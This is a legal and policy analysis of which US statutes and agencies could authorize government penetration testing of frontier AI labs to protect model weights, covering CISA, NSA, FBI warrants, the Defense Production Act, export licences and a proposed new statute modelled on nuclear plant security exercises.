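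These steps apply if the test counts as intelligence assistance. A plain security check probably doesn't count, and if so, the department's general rules on helping civil authorities apply and other Pentagon officials may make the decision.

NSPM-11 now lets the NSA work directly with willing AI companies, so a lab no longer needs CISA as an intermediary. A lab might still prefer to go through CISA, because CISA doesn't decide which models count as covered frontier models and its power to help companies comes from a statute, which a later president couldn't simply withdraw.

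### What CISA may do on a private network

CISA's main powers over private networks are in 6 U.S.C. 659. CISA may give companies technical help "upon request", including teams that hunt for intruders and recommend repairs. The lab could ask for help even if it weren't part of critical infrastructure, but CISA's director has sole discretion over who gets it.

Under the statute, CISA needs the lab's approval before it adds private specialists to a hunt team. The statute has no such rule for NSA staff, though it provides for intelligence agencies to have representatives at the CISA center that runs the teams. A lab that wants to know who is on its servers should therefore ask for a list of the team members' names and employers.

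CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes a security test that a critical infrastructure organization requested and that lasted about three months. The red team sent tailored emails to 13 people. One of them ran two malicious files, but a security control stopped both. The team then found a web shell, a hidden program for controlling a server remotely, which an earlier outside security test had apparently left behind. The team got in through the web shell and about two weeks later controlled a server that managed accounts across the organization's Windows network.

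That test worked much as a consensual test of the example lab would. A few trusted contacts at the organization knew about it and chose targets, and they eventually had the defenders stop blocking the team so that the test could continue. The forgotten web shell is also a good reason to make testers prove that they have removed their tools. Otherwise, a security test that an AI lab paid for could leave thieves a new way in.

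Section 659 gives CISA only one compulsory power over private companies, the power to issue subpoenas. CISA can issue one when it finds a vulnerable system on the internet that seems to relate to critical infrastructure and can't tell who owns it. The subpoena can cover at most 20 devices or systems and demand only basic subscriber details, such as a name and address.

If CISA spotted an outdated server at an address belonging to the lab's cloud provider, and the server met those conditions, CISA could make the provider reveal that the lab rented it. CISA would then have seven days to warn the lab. According to CISA's *Subpoena Process*, the warning must say that responding is voluntary, so the lab could ignore it.

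Mitch and colleagues proposed a voluntary approach that included giving AI developers wider access to government penetration testing. They rated the approach's security benefits as low compared with mandatory standards, because it would reach only companies that chose to engage. CISA's testing has the same problem, since the labs most willing to ask for a test may not be the ones that most need it.

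### The test that CISA can run without permission

CISA has much more power over federal civilian networks. Under 44 U.S.C. 3553(b)(7), it may look for threats and weaknesses there "with or without advance notice to or authorization from agencies". In advisory AA24-193A, CISA described how it used that power against a large civilian agency in 2023. The exercise lasted about eight months, and CISA spent the last three working with the agency's staff.

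The red team broke into one part of the network through a web server that the agency had failed to update. It got into the Windows part by tricking an employee with an email, then found a file of administrators' passwords, some unchanged for over eight years. It then took over the whole Windows network and crossed into the systems of outside partner organizations. The agency's defenders did not detect the team during this phase.

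A fault in one of the team's tools sent 8 gigabytes of traffic in one afternoon, and the agency's security software did not flag it as unusual. A frontier model's weights would probably take up far more data, but the incident suggests that a thief could steal them slowly, in pieces. The route through partner organizations also resembles an attack on the lab through its cloud provider.

The agency had trusted contacts too. The team told them about the unpatched server soon after breaking in, but they still took more than two weeks to apply the available fix, and CISA found that an unknown outsider had exploited the same flaw. So a surprise test can show how an organization responds to a warning as well as how it notices an attack.

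This exercise is the best evidence that someone should have similar power over AI labs, but CISA's current power covers only federal information systems. That power might extend to a service that the example lab runs for a civilian agency, in which case NSA experts could help with the test. It would not cover the lab's training cluster or the servers it uses for ordinary customers.

### Why FBI warrants do not fit a preventive test

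The FBI can enter private computers without the owner's consent if a judge issues a warrant under Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure. Since 2016, Rule 41(b)(6)(B) has let one judge approve remote searches of hacked computers in five or more federal districts, as part of certain hacking investigations.

In 2021, the FBI used a court order to remove web shells that hackers had installed by exploiting flaws in Microsoft Exchange, a program for running email servers. Many owners had already removed the web shells, but hundreds remained. *Court Authorizes FBI to Remove Web Shells from Compromised Microsoft Exchange Servers* (2021), by the law firm Hunton, explains that the FBI sent a command through each web shell to make the server delete only that web shell. The Justice Department warned that owners might still need to fix the flaws and expel the hackers.

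The Justice Department's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People’s Republic of China used to conceal hacking* describes an operation that the department carried out in December 2023 and made public in January 2024. Chinese state hackers had taken over hundreds of American home and small-office routers to disguise their attacks. The government removed their malware and took steps to prevent reinfection. The department says that in January 2024 the government also disrupted a similar network run by Russian military intelligence.

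These operations show that the FBI can enter a computer without suspecting its owner of wrongdoing. The legal scholar James Dempsey, quoted in Lawfare, wrote that the government had "crossed a Rubicon" in 2021 by entering such computers remotely. The owners learned about it afterward, if at all. A supporter of government testing of AI labs could reasonably ask why the government may enter a hacked company's server but may not check a more valuable one before it is hacked.

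To get a warrant under Rule 41, the FBI must show probable cause that the place it wants to search holds something connected to a crime, such as evidence of the crime or property used to commit it. In the FBI's *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B)*, which concerned the routers hacked by China, an agent said the bureau was investigating hackers who had already infected them. A preventive test looks for weaknesses that may never have been used, so the FBI would have no such intrusion to describe to a judge.

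If a foreign hacker planted a web shell on one of the example lab's servers, the FBI could seek a warrant to find and remove it, and NSA experts could help. But the warrant, like a surveillance order, wouldn't let the team test other ways in. It would be safer for an FBI agent to run the search while the NSA expert advised, because the executive order's ban on searches without consent exempts the FBI but not the NSA.

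### How far the limits on military help reach

Because the NSA is part of the Defense Department, limits on military involvement in civilian law enforcement also apply to some of its help. The Posse Comitatus Act, first passed in 1878, makes it a crime to use the armed forces to execute the law unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Posse Comitatus Act and Related Matters* explains that "direct active use" of military investigators by civilian police violates the act. Courts have also asked whether military involvement pervades the civilian operation or subjects people to regulatory or compulsory military power.

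A related statute, 10 U.S.C. 275, requires the Secretary of Defense to write rules that keep service members from directly taking part in searches, seizures and arrests unless another law authorizes it. The Department of Defense's *Defense Support of Civilian Law Enforcement Agencies* (2013) contains those rules and extends them to the department's civilian employees and contractors, including civilian engineers at the NSA. The rules also generally bar department staff from collecting evidence, conducting surveillance or working undercover for the police.

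These limits allow technical support. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that other statutes let the military provide equipment, training and advice to civilian law enforcement. For example, the NSA could explain a piece of malware to the FBI without coming close to a violation.

A CISA test that the example lab has requested would almost certainly not violate the Posse Comitatus Act, since nobody would be enforcing a law against the lab. The NSA's help would probably come under the Department of Defense's *Defense Support of Civil Authorities* (2010), which covers support that civil authorities or other qualifying organizations request, rather than under the rules on supporting law enforcement.

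Help to the FBI is harder to classify because the law enforcement rules exempt intelligence assistance under section 2.6. That exemption would probably cover tracing a foreign intelligence service through the lab's servers, but it would not cover a general check of the lab's defenses, because that isn't intelligence work. The NSA might therefore have more freedom to help the FBI find a spy than to help it find security weaknesses.

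The department's rules also permit actions that mainly serve a military purpose, including protecting trade secrets whose disclosure the law forbids. Officials might argue that this covers model weights. But the provision only exempts actions from the rules' restrictions, and it doesn't give anyone a right to enter the lab. The Posse Comitatus Act would matter more if the NSA helped impose a mandatory test backed by fines, though Congress could remove that problem by expressly authorizing the NSA's role.

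### The 2021 debate over the "blind spot"

Some members of Congress have considered giving the NSA a direct domestic role instead of having it work through other agencies. The debate followed the SolarWinds breach, in which hackers widely believed to be Russian broke into nine federal agencies and many other organizations. On March 25, 2021, the NSA's director, General Paul Nakasone, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that foreign hackers were exploiting a gap between what the NSA could see abroad and what it could see at home.

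KPBS (2021) quoted Nakasone as saying that adversaries understood US law and were "utilizing our own infrastructure" to break in. A hacker in Moscow, for example, could rent a server in Virginia and attack from there. CyberScoop's *US lacks visibility into digital espionage at home, NSA boss says* reported him saying that hackers could set up in the United States, do their work and leave before the government got a warrant. In The Record's *NSA director says U.S. has a blind spot for detecting attacks* (2021), he said the problem was that "we can't see all the dots", rather than a failure to connect them.

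The NSA may know a foreign hacking group's habits better than anyone, yet lose track of the group once it starts using American servers. This is a strong argument for faster detection. Defense One's *Senators Offer to Let NSA Hunt Cyber Actors Inside the US* (2021) reported that senators from both parties offered to help expand the agency's powers.

Others objected on privacy grounds. Hackers choose American servers partly because malicious traffic there blends in with everyone else's, so an agency looking for it could also see much about ordinary people and businesses. Greer had acknowledged in 2010 that Americans distrust powerful, secretive institutions, and that many critics thought the NSA had overstepped with warrantless surveillance after the September 11 attacks. Delays in getting warrants are also a reason to speed up the process, and don't by themselves justify dropping the requirement.

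Nakasone did not ask for the wider powers. In Nextgov's *Director Says NSA’s Domestic Surveillance Authority ‘Rightly’ Limited* (2021), he said his responsibilities as director were "rightly outside of the country" and that partnerships with companies could provide better visibility. He repeated the point in April, when SC Media's *Should NSA monitor your networks?* (2021) quoted him as saying, "I'm not seeking legal authorities either for NSA or U.S. Cyber Command".

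Congress has not since given the NSA a general power to monitor domestic networks. In 2022 it instead passed a law under which critical infrastructure companies are to report major cyber incidents and ransom payments to CISA. The NSA expanded its voluntary work with defense contractors.

Wider monitoring powers might have let the NSA spot a foreign hacker attacking the example lab from a rented American server, but they would not have let it test the lab's defenses.

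## Compelling an assessment under existing statutes

A presidential order to test every frontier AI developer would bind the NSA, but the developers could refuse unless a statute gave the president power over them. The most promising statute is the Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War law for steering private industry toward military needs. It lets the government demand information from companies and inspect their premises and property. Those powers could support some kind of security inspection, but a simulated attack would be much harder to justify.

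### Why an order needs a statute behind it

The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman feared that a strike would stop steel production and ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in their favor. It held that the president's power to give such an order had to come from Congress or the Constitution, and that being commander in chief in wartime was not enough.

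Two statutes, including the Defense Production Act, allowed Truman's government to take private property under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it had not met those conditions. A president who ordered tests of AI labs today without following an available statute would be in a similar position.

Later courts have relied heavily on Justice Jackson's separate opinion in the case, in which he wrote that a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorized an action and weakest when Congress has opposed it. The president's power to order a break-in at the example lab would be near its weakest, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes unauthorized access a crime.

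### The inspection power in the Defense Production Act

Section 705 of the Act (*Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* in the U.S. Code) lets the president get information from "any person", require reports, take sworn testimony, and inspect books, records, "premises or property". This would cover the servers and offices of both the example lab and its cloud provider. This is an advantage over a contract with the lab, which can't bind the provider.

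The president may use these powers as "necessary or appropriate" to enforce or administer the Act. In 2003 Congress added that they can be used for studies of whether US industry can support the national defense. Before an inspection, officials must define its scope and purpose and make sure that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data. If CISA had tested the example lab a month earlier, the lab could argue that CISA's report already provided adequate data.

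A company that willfully refuses can be fined up to $10,000, which is a trivial amount for a frontier lab. But the people responsible could also face up to a year in prison, and a court can order the company to comply. The government generally keeps information confidential if the company asks it to, unless the president decides that withholding the information would harm the national defense.

The president has already delegated most of the Act's powers through *Executive Order 13603* (2012). Covington's *Adjusting Certain Delegations* (2026) explains that the order is a standing delegation that doesn't depend on an emergency. Department heads hold the inspection power for the work the order assigns them. The Secretary of Defense could therefore use that power for some purposes and delegate it to the NSA, or the president could delegate it to the NSA directly.

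The Commerce Department has been the main user of section 705. Its Bureau of Industry and Security surveys companies about their industries and cites the section to make answering compulsory. The bureau's published rules concern these surveys, so a program of visits to AI labs would probably need new rules. The Act normally requires a public comment period, which officials can waive in urgent circumstances.

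### The reporting duty of 2023

President Biden applied section 705 to AI companies in Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023. The order directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing the most powerful models. Until Commerce set its own definition, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data. Companies also had to report very large computing clusters.

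The reports had to cover three subjects that matter for a security assessment: how companies protected the training process from sophisticated attackers, who owned and held the model weights, and what physical and cyber security measures protected the weights. Companies also had to report the results of red-team tests, but these mostly measured whether a model could do something dangerous, such as help make a biological weapon.

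In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would require companies above the thresholds to file the reports every quarter and answer follow-up questions within 30 days. The department argued that the government could not rely on a model for defense without knowing whether hostile actors could disable or manipulate it, and so needed to know how developers protected their models. That reasoning would also support a security inspection.

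Commerce never finished the rule, and President Trump rescinded Biden's order on January 20, 2025. No court had ruled whether section 705 supported it. The rescission ended the order's reporting duty but left the statute unchanged, so a later order could revive the duty. Clause 3(c) of Executive Order 14409, which disclaims mandatory licensing, would not prevent that.

The 2023 duty is a useful precedent for requiring labs to answer questions about weight security, but a weaker one for testing, because the labs wrote the reports themselves and did not have to let anyone in to check them.

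### Whether the Act can support mandatory vetting

Ball and Frazier (2026) argued in *Kicking the Tires* that the Act is an unlikely basis for compulsory vetting of AI models. They wrote in early May, when the administration was considering a review system that would give the government first access to new models.

Ball and Frazier base their argument on the structure of the Defense Production Act. Title I covers government contracts that companies must accept, and Title III covers loans, purchases and other incentives. Title VII, which contains section 705, is a "potpourri" of provisions meant to help administer the rest. They see section 705's power to collect information as a way to find weak points in supply chains that might matter in a war. They say vetting a new model has little direct connection to a specific defense effort or a problem in the industrial base.

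This argument is convincing about the power to block a model's release. Section 705 lets officials gather information but doesn't let them decide when a company may release a product, so the government would need some other authority to do that.

The opposite view begins with the 2003 amendment, which made studying whether US industry can support the national defense a permitted purpose in itself, so officials need not connect the inspection to a compulsory contract or a loan. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) notes that the Act's definition of national defense includes homeland security and protecting critical infrastructure. The military and intelligence agencies already use commercial AI models. The words "in his discretion" might also make judges reluctant to second-guess a president who said that the security of those models mattered.

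Presidents have also interpreted the Act very broadly. According to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026), the Trump administration announced $42 million under it in October to help complete a natural gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. But the pipeline company presumably wanted the money, and a court might be stricter when officials use the Act to enter the premises of a company that objects.

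Section 705 fits a security inspection better than it fits the access to models that Ball and Frazier were discussing. Servers and offices are premises and property in the ordinary sense, and inspecting them doesn't delay a product. If the military relies on a lab's model, a badly protected server is also a weak point in a supply chain, and Ball and Frazier think the information power is meant for that kind of problem.

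Theft is still a difficulty because if a foreign spy copies the example lab's weights, the lab keeps its own copy and can still supply the Pentagon. The theft helps an adversary without obviously reducing what American industry can produce. The government would have a better case if it emphasized sabotage, because altered weights could make the model useless or dangerous to the military. It would also do better to inspect every major developer, since a study of one company that had annoyed the White House would look like a pretext.

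### Whether an inspection can include an attack

The government's best precedent for a broad reading of "inspection" is *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986). After Dow refused to allow a second inspection of a chemical plant, the Environmental Protection Agency hired a photographer to take pictures of it from an airplane. The Supreme Court upheld this, reasoning that when Congress gives an agency power to investigate, it doesn't have to list every technique the agency may use. The government could argue that a simulated attack is how experts inspect a network.

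The comparison is weak because anyone could lawfully have flown over the plant with a camera. Breaking into a server is normally a crime, and a court would probably want clearer language from Congress before reading "inspection" to allow it. Tricking an employee into revealing a password is also hard to reconcile with the rest of section 705, which describes an open process with sworn testimony and a right to bring a lawyer when answering a subpoena.

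If section 705 did authorize a simulated attack, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act's exception for lawfully authorized protective work would probably cover the testers. But FISA's exclusivity rule would still bar them from recording the lab's live traffic, because section 705 doesn't mention surveillance.

For the example lab, a lawful inspection would probably look more like an audit. Inspectors could read the security plan and the reports from the lab's own red teams, question engineers under oath, and examine the rooms where the hardware sits. An engineer could log in and show them who can access the weights and what the system records when someone does. The inspectors would probably find many serious weaknesses this way, but they would learn less about whether the security team would notice a patient intruder.

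Officials might instead order the lab to hire its own security testers and report the results. This is a closer legal question, because section 705 lets officials require reports but does not clearly let them require new testing.

The business-inspection cases suggest that if the lab refused an inspection, it could insist on a warrant or some other court review. But section 705 would at least give the judge a statute that authorizes inspections. Section 707 also protects a company from damages for actions that result from obeying a valid order, so the lab would have some defense if its cloud provider sued it for breaking the rental contract.

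NSA experts could advise Commerce or Defense Department inspectors under the rules on helping other agencies. If the NSA experts accessed the lab's servers themselves without the lab's consent, they could violate the search ban in Executive Order 12333 unless the president amended the order.

### Contracts that a company must accept

Title I gives the government more direct power. Officials can require a company to accept a contract they consider necessary or appropriate for the national defense, and to fill it before other orders. In principle, the Pentagon could order the example lab to supply its model under a contract that included an NSA test.

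A single order for the lab's model probably wouldn't require the president to find that the model is a scarce and critical material. The Act requires that finding only when the government wants to control a material's general distribution in the civilian market, though the Congressional Research Service describes it as a further requirement for using Title I.

The main obstacle is that the lab doesn't sell permission to attack its servers. It sells access to a model, and no regular customer gets such permission with the purchase. Under Commerce Department rules, a supplier can generally reject a compulsory order if the buyer won't accept its regular terms of sale, or if the order is for a service it doesn't perform, unless Commerce directs otherwise. The government would have to argue that security testing was a necessary part of what it was buying, and that argument would be weakest for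 servers unrelated to the order.

The Pentagon nearly tested the limits of Title I in February 2026. *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) explains the law, which officials had raised in their dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude. The Pentagon then excluded Anthropic as a supply chain risk instead of forcing it to accept a contract, so the courts did not have to decide whether the government can use Title I to impose new terms on an AI company.

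### Whether the Act is still in force

In early December 2026 the Defense Production Act was in force, but only until December 11. Congress had earlier extended it from January 30 to September 30, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The latest extension is in section 2004 of a government funding bill (Congressional Record, 2026). The president signed that bill on September 2, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

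Government funding also runs out on December 11. On November 30, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reported that another temporary funding bill was the most likely outcome, perhaps lasting until February or March. Such a bill would extend the Defense Production Act only if Congress included a clause to do so. Congress usually extends the Act eventually. It has reauthorized provisions of the Act at least 53 times since 1950, though it let the Act lapse in October and November 2025 and for most of a year from October 1990.

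During a lapse in the Defense Production Act, agencies cannot issue new compulsory contracts. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* suggests they can arguably still place orders under some contracts that already had priority status.

The effect on section 705 is less clear. Its text lets the president use it for two years after the Act expires, but Congress did not include it among the few sections that survive the general expiry date. The best way to reconcile the two provisions is probably to read them as letting officials finish checking compliance with earlier orders. Starting a new inspection program for AI labs during a lapse would be risky.

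The government has a possible backup in 10 U.S.C. 4818. The statute, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Data Collection Authority of President* (2026), gives the president nearly the same power to inspect premises and property and has no expiry date of its own. But the president may use it only to carry out certain chapters on the defense industrial base, and its definition of national defense leaves out homeland security and critical infrastructure. The statute would be easier to apply to a lab that supplies the Pentagon than to one that doesn't.

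H.R. 7688 would extend the Defense Production Act to September 2031. A House committee approved it 41–0 in April, but nobody had introduced a matching Senate bill by mid-August. The House bill would limit compulsory contracts to declared emergencies and disasters, which would make Title I less useful for compelling AI companies at other times. It would also raise the maximum fine for refusing an inspection to $100,000 and stop the president from using information collected under the Act to obtain sensitive personal details. That last limit would give the example lab another reason to keep inspectors away from customers' conversations.

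### Emergency economic and communications powers

Ball and Frazier briefly considered two other laws and dismissed both, because using them to vet models would require strained interpretations that courts would probably reject. The laws are also poorly suited to security inspections.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act applies when the president declares a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes largely from abroad. Theft of AI models by foreign spies could easily meet that description. The president may then investigate, block or regulate transactions in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, and may require records of those transactions.

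Americans own and control the example lab's servers. A foreign investor's stake might let officials ask about that investor's rights and access to the lab's technology, but treating every server as foreign property because of that stake would be a stretch. The act also has no inspection clause like section 705. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held that the act's power to regulate imports did not include tariffs, so judges may be skeptical of other powers that Congress didn't mention.

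Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 is much more drastic. If the president proclaims a war or threat of war involving the United States, the government may close or take control of a wire communication facility, paying the owner fair compensation. A separate provision for radio equipment also applies in other national emergencies.

The government could argue that a data center is a facility for wire communication because it sends and receives messages over cables. If that argument succeeded, the government could take over the example lab's servers and then, presumably, let the NSA test them. But Congress wrote the section with telephone and telegraph companies in mind, and did not give the president a lesser power to inspect. Taking over a business to test its security would be hard to defend, and a court might well see the seizure as an excuse for a test that Congress never authorized.

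### Conditions on export licenses

Export controls could give the government more practical influence. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a license to send sensitive technology abroad and can attach conditions to the license. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign employee inside the United States can also count as an export. If Commerce required a license for a model's weights, a lab with foreign engineers might need a license for those engineers to keep doing their jobs.

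The department could then make a security assessment a condition of the license. Its 2024 program for data centers abroad is a precedent. The program offered easier access to advanced American chips if operators showed that their security was good enough and agreed to on-site reviews by US officials. The 2018 act also allows inspections before a license is granted, though officials would mainly be checking whether an export was safe to approve.

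A license could in principle require a lab to undergo a simulated attack, because the lab would agree to that condition in exchange for the license. Its agreement makes the arrangement closer to a government contract than to a search. The NSA could carry out the test for Commerce, or the license could name the NSA directly as the tester.

The condition would only work if the lab needed the license. A lab could avoid needing one by keeping the weights in the United States and limiting access to staff who don't count as foreign under the rules, although for most frontier labs this would mean losing valuable people. The condition would also have to serve the purposes of export control. Testing the servers that store a controlled model plausibly serves them, since a thief abroad would get the same technology as a buyer. A test of the lab's payroll system would be much harder to connect to the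 export.

Commerce's June directive to Anthropic showed how quickly the department can use these powers against a developer, but it did not give officials the right to inspect the company's servers.

| Statute | What it compels | Who may use it | Whether the NSA could do the testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, section 705 | Reports, testimony and inspection of records, premises and property | The president; department heads for their assigned work | It could help with an audit; authority for a simulated attack is doubtful |
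| Defense Production Act, Title I | Acceptance and priority of defense contracts | The president; the Commerce and Defense departments, among others | Only if the government can impose a testing term, which is doubtful |
| 10 U.S.C. 4818 | Nearly the same as section 705, for certain defense industry programs | The president | Perhaps an audit of a defense supplier |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Records and limits on transactions involving foreign property interests | The president, after declaring an emergency | Probably not |
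| Communications Act, section 706 | Closure or government control of communications facilities | The president, after proclaiming a war or threat of war for wire facilities | Only after a takeover that would be hard to justify |
| Export Control Reform Act | Compliance with license conditions | The Commerce Department | Yes, if the lab needs a license and accepts a testing condition |

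## What a new law would have to provide

Existing statutes might support an audit of an unwilling AI company, but none clearly lets the government attack the company's network to test its defenses. Congress could authorize such tests by law, using the mock attacks it already requires on nuclear power plants as a model.

### The mock attacks on nuclear plants

Since 2005, 42 U.S.C. 2210d has required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the civilian agency that licenses nuclear plants, to evaluate security at least once every three years at the types of facility it considers appropriate. Each evaluation includes a force-on-force exercise, in which mock attackers try to reach vital equipment and the plant's guards try to stop them. The exercise must simulate, as far as practicable, the "design basis threat", the NRC's description of the attackers a plant has to be able to defeat.

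The law makes the NRC responsible for the evaluations but does not specify who should play the attackers. In 2004 the industry's trade association gave that job to Wackenhut, a security company that also guarded about half of the country's plants. Critics objected that the company would be testing its own guards. The 2005 law requires the NRC to limit conflicts of interest that could influence an exercise.

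The statute sets no fine for losing, but the NRC must make sure that the operator corrects any serious weakness. Operators have a strong reason to comply because, as Mitch and colleagues note, the NRC can suspend or revoke a plant's license. The NRC may also suspend an evaluation that would put a plant at risk during a heightened threat. Every year, it sends Congress a classified and an unclassified report on the results and repairs. The unclassified report lets the public see how plants did in general without revealing how to attack them.

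A law on AI labs could copy most of this, but a software company differs from a nuclear plant, most importantly in who might attack it. NRC rules don't require a plant to protect itself against an enemy of the United States, including a foreign government. The example lab's main threat is a foreign intelligence service, so in this respect Congress would be asking more of the lab than it asks of a nuclear plant.

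A three-year cycle would also be too slow, since the lab might train several new models and replace many of its servers between tests. In a nuclear exercise, the attackers carry laser weapons and a separate shift of armed guards protects the plant, whereas a network test would normally run on servers that customers are using. A plant is also in one place, but copies of the weights may be in several data centers.

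The exercises under the nuclear law simulate armed ground assaults, and the NRC checks plants' computer security mainly through separate inspections. So even that law is not a precedent for compulsory hacking.

### RAND's proposal for AI developers

Mitch and colleagues at RAND looked for lessons in how the United States enforces security rules in other industries, including nuclear power, chemicals, electricity, health care and payment cards. They count seven sets of rules, although their list names eight. They also interviewed 17 people in early 2025, few of whom worked at AI labs.

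The clearest lesson from other sectors is that someone has to check whether companies meet security standards. Health care regulators at first relied largely on organizations to assess themselves. When the regulators began auditing a sample, they found that many lacked basic safeguards for electronic records. Pentagon auditors found similar problems in 2019 among contractors that had vouched for their own security. Some electricity companies did not fully follow voluntary standards, and in 2005 Congress gave the industry body the power to penalize them. These cases are good evidence for compulsory checks, but they don't show who should do them. There was also too little public data to tell which rules produced the best security.

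Legal powers are also of little use without staff to enforce them. The health care regulator's investigative staff fell by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023, to 60 at one point, while breaches rose sharply. Congress let the chemical program's legal authority expire in 2023, so CISA can no longer enforce it. A law on AI labs would need to provide a reliable budget for enforcement and should not expire after a few years.

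RAND's strongest model is a new statute enforced by a Commerce Department regulator. Congress would create the regulator by expanding CAISI, the department's AI evaluation center. The regulator would sort developers by the computing power they use for training. Developers that use more than 10^26 operations would have to defend against foreign states and undergo regular audits and government penetration tests. Testers from the NSA or CISA could run the penetration tests and would report the results to Commerce.

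A lab that failed would get a plan with deadlines, such as 90 days for moderate problems and 30 for critical ones. If it didn't fix the problems in time, Commerce could fine it. The researchers' examples range from $100,000 for incomplete paperwork to $10 million, plus perhaps $5 million a day, for severe failures. They would cap the total at a share of annual revenue, such as 2 percent. At the highest of these rates, a lab with $10 billion in revenue would reach the cap after 38 days, and further delay would add nothing to its fines. The regulator's power to halt the training or release of a model would therefore matter more than the fines.

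The researchers also describe two weaker sets of rules. Under one, the government would authorize developers for federal use, and under the other, an industry group would certify its members. Both would cost the industry less, but developers could choose not to take part.

They separately recommend that the NSA and CISA offer voluntary red-team tests. Government teams can draw on classified intelligence about how China and Russia attack, and they can spend many months on a network, while private tests typically last two or three months. But government red teams have trouble keeping staff and are in demand across the military, and CISA lost red-team personnel in early 2025. Labs may also worry about exposing trade secrets and customers' data, disrupting their services, or attracting more regulation.

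The researchers suggest building trust by starting with a "purple team" exercise, in which the attackers work openly with the lab's defenders. That would help the defenders learn, but it could not show whether they would notice an unannounced attack. Making the tests compulsory would solve the problem of reluctant labs but worsen the staff shortage.

### The parts of a statute

A statute for testing the example lab would need at least ten parts, each of which deals with a different legal obstacle.

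| Part | What it would provide | Obstacle it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Duties for developers above a public threshold and for the cloud providers that store their weights | Contracts bind only the companies that sign them |
| Power to test | Express permission to enter systems, deceive staff at work and copy a dummy weights file | The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and doubt about whether "inspection" includes an attack |
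| Agency in charge | A named regulator, and an express role for NSA staff | The limits on the NSA's missions, the search ban in Executive Order 12333 and the Posse Comitatus Act |
| Notice and review | Notice to the lab's leaders, time to object and a warrant | The Fourth Amendment |
| Scope | A limited number of tests each year, on listed systems, under a written plan | The constitutional problem of inspectors who can test anything at any time |
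| Personal data | A ban on reading customers' conversations or entering employees' private accounts | Customers' and employees' own rights, which the lab can't waive |
| Liability | Government compensation for damage, and protection for companies that comply | The government's immunity from many lawsuits, and claims under private contracts |
| Use of findings | Limits on who may see the results and what they may do with them | Rules that let the NSA share information widely within the government |
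| Penalties | Large fines for refusing a test or failing to make repairs | The trivial fine in the Defense Production Act |
| Reports to Congress | A yearly report in classified and public versions | The 1959 law that lets the NSA keep its activities secret |

Defining which models the law covers would be difficult. Training compute is easy to measure, but developers keep finding ways to train capable models with less of it, so a fixed compute threshold could soon miss models worth stealing. The NSA's threshold for covered frontier models fits the danger better, but it is secret. Congress could combine the two approaches by publishing a low compute threshold for registration and having the regulator tell each registered developer in writing whether it must undergo tests. The law should use general criteria, because a court might treat a statute aimed at one company as an unconstitutional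 punishment. It could also exempt models whose weights the developer publishes, since anyone can already obtain them.

The law should plainly describe the testing methods it allows. A sentence allowing testers to "access a covered system without the knowledge of its security staff" would be much safer than another reference to inspecting property. Congress should also address state law. California has its own laws against hacking and secretly recording calls, and private testers would have more reason than federal officials to fear a state prosecution.

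A new law probably doesn't need to let the testers record the lab's live traffic, because they can watch their own connections and use test accounts with invented messages. If Congress wanted them to record other people's messages, FISA's exclusivity rule would require the law to say so expressly. Congress could also change the Stored Communications Act, but customers could still argue that the recording violated their Fourth Amendment rights, which a statute can't waive.

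The statute could require the regulator to notify the lab's leaders of a test but not its security team, as the inspection cases suggest. It should also let the regulator postpone a test if the lab is dealing with a real intruder, as the NRC can during a heightened threat.

A new law would have to give labs a separate right to compensation for damage caused by testing. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the government for negligence by its employees, but it excludes claims based on policy choices or on the negligence of independent contractors. If a test crashed a lab's service for a day, a judge might decide that choosing to attack a live server was a policy choice, and the lab could bear the whole loss from a test it had no power to refuse. A cap on claims would protect the Treasury, but it should be high enough to make testers careful.

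The rules on findings could follow the terms of a good voluntary agreement, with a fixed deadline for reporting flaws in other companies' products to those companies. The law would also have to expressly cite the Freedom of Information Act to reliably exempt the findings from public requests.

Congress should not fine a lab merely for failing a test, since that would encourage it to prepare for the test instead of for real attackers. Fines make more sense for refusing a test, warning its security team about one or leaving a serious flaw unrepaired. The regulator should probably have to seek them in federal court. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a defendant facing civil penalties for securities fraud was entitled to a jury trial, and a lab could argue that the same rule applies to penalties a regulator imposes itself.

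RAND proposed publishing yearly results without naming labs, but there are so few frontier developers that readers could easily guess which lab had done badly. The public report could instead combine several years of results, showing how often testers reached the dummy weights and how long defenders took to notice. The classified version would name the labs and should list any flaw the NSA had asked to keep secret.

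### Which agency should lead

The NSA has the most relevant skills for this role. It knows how foreign intelligence services attack, and a regulator without that knowledge might approve a test based on methods no serious spy would use. The NSA also wants to keep American model weights out of Chinese hands, so its interests largely match the lab's.

The NSA has a conflict of interest when the testers find an unknown flaw in widely used software, because it might want to keep the flaw secret for its own operations. This conflict affects only some findings, but they include the kind of flaw a foreign intelligence service would be most likely to use.

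Access would also tempt the NSA to use what its testers see for purposes other than security testing. The lab has foreign customers, some of whom the NSA could lawfully target for intelligence, and their conversations may be stored on the servers the testers enter. The NSA's reviewers would also like to know more about the lab's unreleased models. A ban on such use would help, but the lab could hardly check whether a secret agency was obeying it.

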